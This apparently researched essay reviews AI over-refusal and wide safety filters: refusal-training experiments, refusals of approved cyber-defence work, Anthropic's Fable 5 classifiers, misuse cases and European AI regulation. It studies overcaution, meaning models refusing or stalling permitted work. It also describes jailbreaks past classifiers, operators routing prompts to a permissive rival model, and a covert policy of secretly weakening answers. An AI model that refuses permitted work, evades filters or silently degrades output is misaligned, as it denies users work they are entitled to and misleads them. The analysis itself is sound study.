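If stock refusals teach a model to react to words, a developer could leave them out of the training examples. Kim and Kim tested this remedy in September 2026, in four steps:

1. They took 256 harmful requests with their refusals from an existing safety dataset, and 1,024 ordinary requests with helpful answers.
2. They had a larger model rearrange each refusal into a stock phrase followed by at least two sentences of explanation.
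3. They made several versions of the dataset. One kept both parts, one kept only the stock phrase and one kept only the explanation. In a further version, the explanation named the act in question, for example "counterfeiting money is illegal" in place of "this kind of behavior is illegal".
4. They fine-tuned fresh copies of four small models on each version, keeping everything else the same, and tested them on harmless and harmful requests.

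The figures are the percentages of requests Llama 3.1 8B answered, so a good model scores high in the first column and low in the other two.

| Training answers | XSTest (safe) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the act | 80 | 4 | 5 |

The model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The one trained on reasons gave instructions for the balloon and still warned against blowing up a house.

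Kim and Kim call the level of safety comparable, which is slightly generous. Mistral 7B answered none of the MaliciousInstruct requests after the usual training, 6% after training on reasons, and 8% when the reasons named the act. On four tests that included jailbreaks, training on reasons did not make the models more compliant. Llama complied with 20% of the harmful requests instead of 21%, and Mistral with 15% instead of 16%. Overall, training on reasons removed about half of Llama's false refusals on XSTest but led to a few more answers to openly harmful requests.

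Repeated wording caused part of the excessive refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama answered only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, though the phrase has nothing to do with danger. When they used 15 differently worded refusals instead of a fixed one, it answered 55%. All the models in the main experiments had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and large developers use more elaborate training, so the gains may be smaller for the best models.

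### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

Test prompts can show how often a model wrongly refuses, but not whom those refusals hurt. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The organisers had approved the students' work, so the study treats every refusal as a mistake. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

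| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The other three tasks, which concerned passwords, firewalls and network scanning, had lower refusal rates than the first four in the table.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of the rest. But judging by these percentages, only about 120 requests contained any of the words, and they account for roughly 36 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a program given only the suspicious words and any claim of authorisation scored 0.57,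 while one given a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.83. The models were probably reacting to a request's general resemblance to an attack rather than to individual words. That is just as unhelpful to defenders, because their questions are bound to resemble an attacker's.

Telling the models about the competition made them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Students may have been more likely to explain themselves when a request sounded bad, so Campbell and colleagues had the claims of authorisation edited out of those requests while keeping the technical content. This lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused,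 but it gave a full answer to a version that called the competition a "challenge" and didn't mention the athletes.

The study's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) gives the broader finding some support. It reports that claims of legal authority also increased refusals, in small models that organisations run on their own computers.

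Attackers often falsely claim to be security researchers, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat the claim as a trick. A model can't check the claim, so it has good reason to give it little weight, but much less reason to hold it against the person making it.

The true refusal rates were probably lower than the published ones. Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases, including "could be used for", which might easily appear in a helpful explanation of a piece of malware. In a sample of 200 answers, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. This overcounting could also distort the comparison between tasks if answers about malware contain more warnings than answers about logs.

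### Who bears the cost

Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose models without safety training, while defenders usually have to use the models their organisation allows. When a model refuses a question, a person can take the time to rephrase it, but an automated agent in the middle of repairing a hacked system may stop.

Over-refusal also hurts people whose ordinary work involves unpleasant material. *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse harmless tasks, such as translation, when the text itself contains something harmful. Courts handle a lot of such text. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested five models on the kind of translation and summarising that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court needs in four languages. Some models never refused but added disclaimers to over a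 quarter of their outputs, which a refusal rate would miss. A short system prompt about the institution's work halved the problem. Altering the model to remove refusals altogether also worked, but made it much more likely to help with harmful requests.

Users of cheaper models often get more refusals. In Jordan's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused five times as many of the hard OR-Bench prompts as Opus 5, and GPT-5 mini refused over twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Google's cheaper Flash refused fewer than Pro. These rates don't measure how much a refusal matters to the person who gets it. *Say No Too Often* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap among the field's main open problems.

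### How much over-refusal does safety require?

Some developers have reduced over-refusal by making their models less safe. Between early 2023 and early 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the later version refused only 62% of toxic prompts. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, which rarely refused safe prompts but refused only 81% to 84% of unsafe ones. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

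Other models have improved on either harmlessness or over-refusal while getting little or no worse on the other. Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, with no clear rise in over-refusal. Anthropic says that Opus 5 kept its high rate of harmless responses and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In Jordan's tests, Gemini 3 Flash refused about a quarter as many of the hard OR-Bench prompts as GPT-5 mini, but nearly as many StrongREJECT prompts (94.9% against 97.4%). It refused noticeably fewer HarmBench prompts, so the tradeoff remains.

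Most of the over-refusal of 2023 therefore came from flawed training methods. Llama 2's refusal to discuss checkers made nobody safer, and better training has removed nearly all mistakes of that kind. But a researcher and an attacker may type the same dual-use request, and no amount of training on the text alone will teach a model to tell them apart.

Some models refuse harmless requests in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous germ, or one from a toxin or an organism under especially strict controls. According to the leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the test, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless versions and 82% of the most dangerous ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% and 100%. Opus 4.7 was much worse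 than its predecessors at telling the versions apart, and it refused no more of the dangerous ones.

It isn't obvious that a model should refuse even the most dangerous versions. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could also be a first step in designing an antidote. A model couldn't judge these requests much better without knowing who is asking and why.

Training may also not be the main cause of these refusals. Nearly all the Claude refusals carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that they came from Anthropic's service rather than from the models themselves. Jordan separated the two for Opus 5 and found that the model refused 6.2% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, while Anthropic's classifier blocked another 17.4%.

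## Filters set wide on purpose: Claude Fable 5

The classifier that blocked those extra prompts is a separate program from the model, so Anthropic can make it stricter or looser without retraining Claude. Anthropic can also set a classifier to block requests that the company knows are probably harmless, as it did in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology.

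### How a safety classifier works

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds a safety classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and allow. They prepare training data based on those rules, train the classifier on it, and test whether it flags the right requests. To change what the classifier blocks, they rewrite the rules and repeat the process.

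Requests range from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, and the classifier blocks those past a set boundary. If Anthropic put that boundary exactly where the danger begins, some dangerous requests would get through, because classifiers make mistakes and attackers disguise what they want. Anthropic therefore puts the boundary some way into the harmless range. The requests between the boundary and the start of real danger form the safety margin, and the filter blocks them even though they are probably harmless.

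The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) points out that a jailbreak only slightly past the filter will usually unlock something inside the margin, which is unlikely to do harm.

When the filter blocks a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model from the company's Opus series answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, outside developers who build the model into their software have to set up this fallback themselves. If they don't, their users may get no answer.

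How much a user loses in a fallback depends on how much worse the second model is at the task. Someone who asks what causes a fever loses almost nothing, while a scientist designing a protein may lose most of the benefit of using Fable 5. The protection depends on the same difference, because a dangerous user also gets the second model's help unless that model's own filter stops the request.

### Why rare dangers cause so many false positives

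Very few people who ask about biology want to build a weapon, so even an accurate filter will stop mostly harmless requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are dangerous, and the filter stops 99 of them. It also stops about 500,000 harmless requests, or about 5,000 for each dangerous one.

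This filter could still be worth having by Nesse's smoke-detector reasoning. If each false positive costs its user the equivalent of $1, the filter breaks even when stopping a dangerous request is worth about $5,000. If a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage, the filter would pay for itself if at least 1 in 2 million of the dangerous requests it stopped would otherwise have led to an attack.

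But this calculation compares the filter with no filter at all. A developer deciding how wide to make a filter should compare it with a narrower one. Suppose the narrower one catches 98% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.75% of harmless ones.

| Out of 10 million requests (illustrative) | Wide filter | Narrower filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 99 | 98 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 2 |
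| Harmless requests stopped | about 500,000 | about 75,000 |

The wide filter stops one more dangerous request than the narrower one, but it also produces about 425,000 more false positives. To justify the extra width, stopping that one request would have to be worth $425,000, more than 80 times as much as in the first calculation. A wide filter can therefore be well worth having even if a slightly narrower one would be better. To find out whether that is the case here, we would need to know how many dangerous requests each version misses.

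### The launch in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Claude Mythos Preview, but adds filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Another filter screens for distillation, or training a competing model on Claude's answers.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it went much further with Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and did better than specialised protein models although nobody had trained them for the task. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus.

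The evidence of danger came from tests like this one rather than from any attack. Anthropic judged that the unfiltered model could not yet replace the world-leading experts a team would need to develop a new biological weapon. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", and thought the model could already speed up the work of a team that had experts.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions set off any of the filters. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom weren't doing biology, so it is a poor measure of how often the filters affected those who were. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that even the question "What is protein?" set off a filter. Some users also reported that harmless requests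 had stopped their sessions mid-task, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

The cybersecurity filter was also wide. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine defensive work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Models refused to do the same kind of work for the students in the cyber-defence competition.

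Anthropic published evidence that the cybersecurity filter stopped attacks. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. People offered rewards for finding jailbreaks spent over 1,000 hours searching without finding a universal one, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made some progress towards one in a short test.

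Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users until 1 July.

Anthropic argued that the Amazon method had reached only the safety margin. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that this would also flag more harmless requests in ordinary coding. If Anthropic's account is right, programmers got more false positives from a classifier built to block a method that gave attackers nothing new.

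### Narrower filters in August and September

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. To build the new one, it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and learning biology, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work.

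The filter still blocked requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, such as those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. To show how closely useful and dangerous work can overlap, it cited captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

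The 85% figure may not cover all biology fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published on 1 September, describes it as a fall in how often the filter flags harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that is what Anthropic measured, total biology fallbacks fell by less than 85%, unless such questions accounted for nearly all of them. Either way, most of the improvement went to people who were losing little, because an Opus model can also answer basic questions such as what a protein is.

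Anthropic defended the original filter by saying it would otherwise have had to hold back Fable 5 for "weeks or months" while it improved its safeguards. The dates support this, since the narrower filter arrived just over eight weeks after the launch. Waiting for it would have delayed access for programmers, lawyers and everyone else outside biology, and biologists would have gained nothing because they would have been using an Opus model either way. The wide filter was clearly less of a burden on users than withholding the model altogether, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview in April.

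Anthropic may have had more than those two options. It could perhaps have had a better filter ready by June if it had put more people on the work sooner. By its own account, it doubled the staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards only in the month before the launch. Some of the false positives were also easy to fix. Understanding AI's question about protein got a normal answer within days, long before the August update, so blocking it can hardly have been essential to safety.

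Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with a new cybersecurity filter. Anthropic said the filter produced 60% fewer false positives or, more precisely, that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let people use the model to find software flaws, which Anthropic had previously considered too ambiguous to allow. Because the old filter had blocked those requests on purpose, the figure doesn't show how much better the classifier had become at telling requests apart. The comparison was also with the previous filter on Fable 5, which Anthropic had made stricter in late June.

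The new filter still sent several kinds of dual-use work to Opus models, including writing exploits, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points), and searching for flaws in compiled programs without their source code. Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. Users could therefore still expect more interruptions than with Opus 5, but fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch.

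Some of the remaining false positives cost users money. If the biology filter blocks a request before the model begins to answer, Anthropic still charges for it, to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity. Anthropic justifies this by saying that the biology filter and the others it charges for had the lowest false positive rates as of September, but it doesn't give the rates.

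Anthropic offered biologists trusted access instead of a looser filter. At the June launch, it promised that some biomedical researchers could join a programme "in the coming weeks". By the time it released Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research, with its other safeguards still in place. At that point, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

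Other companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. It offers less restricted access to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which leaves out independent researchers.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users couldn't see. On page 13 of a 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would make the model less effective at helping people develop the most advanced language models. The restriction covered tasks such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips.

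*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since removed. Flagged requests would not trigger a fallback or a notice. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity while it ran, or using a version with slightly different weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

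The company feared that other developers would use Claude to build systems that were as dangerous but less well safeguarded. It also wrote that "we remain uncertain about the severity of these risks", as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The case for this precaution was therefore weaker than the case for the biology filter, which was at least based on tests of what the model could do.

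Researchers began protesting within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to be underhandedly denied access to the best models for his work. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who had worked at Anthropic on an AI scientist, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would make people more suspicious of AI safety in general.

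The low rate of 0.03% did little to limit the damage, because nobody could tell whether they were affected. A user who sees a fallback can rephrase the question, switch to another model or complain, but a researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may abandon a good idea because the code didn't work, or publish a misleading measurement of what Fable 5 can do. Each time the model did badly, anyone working on language models had to consider whether its answer had been weakened. Secrecy does make the filter harder to evade, since attackers who can see what it blocks can keep rewording a request until it passes. But it also prevents honest users from reporting false positives, which Anthropic needs to know about to improve the filter.

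Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June, about a day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman. The restriction remained in place, but flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### What the evidence of misuse supports

In September, Anthropic published the first substantial evidence that people were trying to use its models for worrying biological research. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, all involving working scientists who had got around the company's ban on use from certain countries.

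In May, an existing biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. They planned to do the work at a military research institute. In another case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models left the researcher with two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies.

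In the remaining cases, the filters let most or all of the work through. Two researchers used Claude in projects on venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or poisons. Opus 5 took about an hour to write a third user's entire grant application on how poxviruses disable the immune system. The classifiers on those models targeted known biological weapons, not dual-use research in general.

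Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these scientists intended harm. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, but that goes beyond the published evidence. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

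None of the five cases involved Fable 5 or a Mythos model, so none shows the wide filter stopping an attempt. The filter may have deterred such attempts, but there are other possible explanations. Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months that Anthropic examined, and the two cases in which filters held were discovered in May, before its release.

The cases support blocking dual-use research, since the narrower filters on other models let it through. Fable 5's filter blocked such research both in June and after the August update. The cases offer little support for blocking the simple questions that Anthropic has allowed since August. The scientists needed help with grant applications, experimental designs and data, and none is reported to have got it through simple questions such as what a protein is or what a blood test means. On this evidence, the August filter was better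 targeted than the one it replaced.

That judgement would change if the August filter also let through many more disguised requests. Anthropic published no rate of missed dangerous requests with the update. It said only that it had verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. In the invented example above, the narrower filter stopped 85% fewer harmless requests than the wide one but missed twice as many dangerous ones. A company that reported only the 85% would make the change appear to have no downside.

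Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A filter that blocked all biology would therefore have stopped mostly harmless work, even among the users Anthropic had most reason to suspect.

The benefit of a company's filter also depends on what its rivals offer. The service behind the chikungunya request had dozens of life scientists as customers. Its developers responded to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive prompts to a competitor's more permissive model. They had Claude write much of the code for this and described the task as a way to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the service in May, but the operator was back within days.

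The fallback also leaves a gap. Since at least August, biology requests that Fable 5's filter blocks have gone to Opus 5, the model that wrote the poxvirus application. Opus 5 has its own filter against known weapons, but it still helps with much dual-use research, though it is less capable in biology than Fable 5.

Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone can't permit beneficial uses of dual-use biology while preventing harmful ones, because it can't reliably tell what a user intends. The company now favours checking who users are and where they work. That would let a vetted vaccine researcher ask questions the filter blocks for everyone else, but researchers who haven't been admitted to the programme still have to use an Opus model.

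## Bans and laws that came before the evidence or the standards

Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology filter as soon as it had trained a better one. Government orders and laws restricting AI usually cover more people and take longer to change. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT before finishing its investigation. In 2024 the European Union set dates for duties before anyone had written their technical details.

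### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante, Italy's privacy authority, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, anyone who handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell people what happens to their data. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. Ten days later the Garante's president issued an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's press release, reprinted by VareseNews (2023), mentioned the leak but objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of data. It also said that OpenAI had failed to inform the people concerned.

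The order restricted the processing of data, and OpenAI complied by blocking access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It also offered to cooperate, and its managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, of which OpenAI had to meet seven by 30 April:

1. Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT.
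2. Let those people object to that use.
3. Let people correct false statements about themselves or, where that was technically impossible, have their data erased.
4. Show users the notice before they registered or returned to the service.
5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
6. Let users object to training on their data if it chose legitimate interest.
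7. Ask users their age and turn away those who said they were minors.

The other two were a publicity campaign in the Italian media and a plan for checking ages properly, since children can lie when asked their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it disappeared. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that by then OpenAI had added a form that let all European users, not only Italians, keep their chats out of its training data.

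The order was only partly a precaution, because the Garante believed OpenAI was already breaking the law. But it acted before completing an investigation or hearing the company's side. It could have ordered the same changes, with the same deadline, while leaving the service running. None of the seven conditions dealt with the security fault, which OpenAI had already repaired.

The best defence of the ban is that it worked quickly. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes within weeks because a regulator forced it to, and would not have made them voluntarily. The same commentary describes a gentler method, used in June 2024, when Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta went ahead almost a year later, with clearer notices and better ways to object, and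 nobody lost a service they were using in the meantime. But the Irish regulator knew about Meta's plan in advance, whereas ChatGPT had been public for four months when the Garante stepped in.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. The court held that the Garante had lost authority over the case in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its European base, and should have handed over its file then. PPC Land reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, so the judgment doesn't show that the Garante was wrong about OpenAI's use of data. The judgment also didn't concern the ban, which the Garante had imposed before OpenAI had a European base.

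### What the ban did to programmers

The most quoted figure about the ban is that it halved the output of Italian programmers. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a paper finished while the ban was still in force. The paper used records for more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

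Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated the ban's effect using difference-in-differences, which takes the change among Italians and subtracts the change in a similar group that the ban did not affect. Comparing only Italian output before and after the ban would be misleading, because Easter was a week away and many people were about to go on holiday. If Italian output had fallen by 8% and French and Austrian output by 5%, the estimated effect of the ban would be a drop of 3 percentage points. The method assumes that without the ban, Italian output would have changed by as much as French and Austrian output.

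Kreitmeir and Raschky's 50% figure covers only how likely a user was to publish a "release", a finished version of a program that others can download. On an average day, about 24 in 1,000 users in the affected group published one. In the first two working days of the ban, the figure for Italians fell by about 12 in 1,000 relative to their neighbours. The margin of error is wide enough to include a drop of a tenth or of nine tenths.

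The drop also appeared only among users who had listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Users who had not listed one showed no significant change. Neither group showed a significant change in three broader measures of activity, which counted things like uploads of new code. The effect on releases was gone by the third working day. Programmers who put off a release from Monday to Wednesday would produce the same result, and a delay that short would do very little harm to anyone.

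In June 2024 the same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. On an average day 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the ban had no significant effect on that share. The ban did make Italians less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or a request for a change). The probability fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.42%.

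The results differed by experience. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more productive without ChatGPT. The share who did some work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The effect peaked two days into the ban and then shrank. Users who had joined earlier showed no significant change in total output but closed fewer issues. The evidence for this decline is weak because it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

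Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have distracted beginners.

The 50% figure should no longer be quoted as the effect of the ban on output, because its authors have withdrawn the paper it came from and replaced it with one that covers over four times as many users and shows no overall fall. The newer result doesn't show that bans on AI are harmless, because both papers measured the loss of one tool, for a few days, among people who had substitutes and could get round the ban. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and Google searches for virtual private networks, which disguise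 a user's location, jumped after the ban. The ban also affected ChatGPT as it was in early 2023. Programmers now hand whole projects to AI systems, so losing them for a month would do far more harm.

### What the ban did to share prices

Share prices also help estimate the cost, since they reflect what investors expect a firm to earn. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) paired 228 Italian companies with 228 others of similar industry, size and profitability from the EU and the United Kingdom. They compared companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist, such as consultancies and publishers, with the rest. The share prices of the more exposed Italian companies fell behind by around 9% during the ban.

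The 9% is the gap between Italy and the rest of Europe, not a fall in the companies' share prices. In Italy, exposed companies did roughly 4% worse than less exposed ones during those weeks, while elsewhere in Europe they did 4.7% better. Over half of the gap is therefore a gain that Italian companies missed.

The Italian stock market did not react significantly to the ban. Bertomeu and colleagues think some companies gained from it while others lost. Small firms did about 7% worse than large ones, and young firms about 7% worse than old ones, which would make sense if ChatGPT had been helping newcomers compete with established rivals. On this reading, the ban shifted more value between Italian companies than it destroyed, and favoured those that were already large.

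The exposed companies' shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back. If investors had been worried only about a few weeks without a chatbot, the loss should have been small and brief. They may have feared that Italy would restrict AI again, in which case the precedent caused the loss, which outlasted the ban. Or something else may have been depressing these shares, in which case the estimate is too high. The study tested for one such cause and found that exposed companies did not fall behind when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy in August 2022.

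Bertomeu presented the result as a warning. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), an interview with his university, quotes him as saying that the Garante acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials" and that regulators should weigh costs and benefits first. The advice is reasonable, but his own figures don't include a total cost for the ban. The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the 9% and reports on financial analysts instead. During the ban, analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

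### The AI Act's missing standards

The Garante reversed its order in four weeks, but the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, took longer to correct. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. The rest are AI systems built into products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

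Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which are written by two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission checks the standards against the law and lists the ones it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it has met the corresponding legal duty. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to work out what the law requires and prove that it was right.

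The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In 2023 the Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary shortcut. If a draft did well in public consultation, they would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard on quality management systems took legal effect on 14 October 2026, ten weeks after companies would have had to comply.

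Governments were late too. The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed this deadline, its second miss, and that several countries had yet to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Six months before the high-risk duties were due to apply, some companies could not be sure whether the duties covered them, how to comply or who would check.

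In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties until the standards were ready. The duties would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and to AI in regulated products after twelve months. Each group also had a final date that would have applied even if the standards weren't ready. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to the standards and kept only the final dates, as the Council of the EU recorded in May 2026. The duties for stand-alone systems moved by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

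According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. By then, companies that had prepared on time had paid for most of the work. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

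From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans selling or using AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. Here the harm came before the law, since "nudification" apps were already widespread, and legislators could describe in detail what they wanted to stop.

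### The argument over the delay

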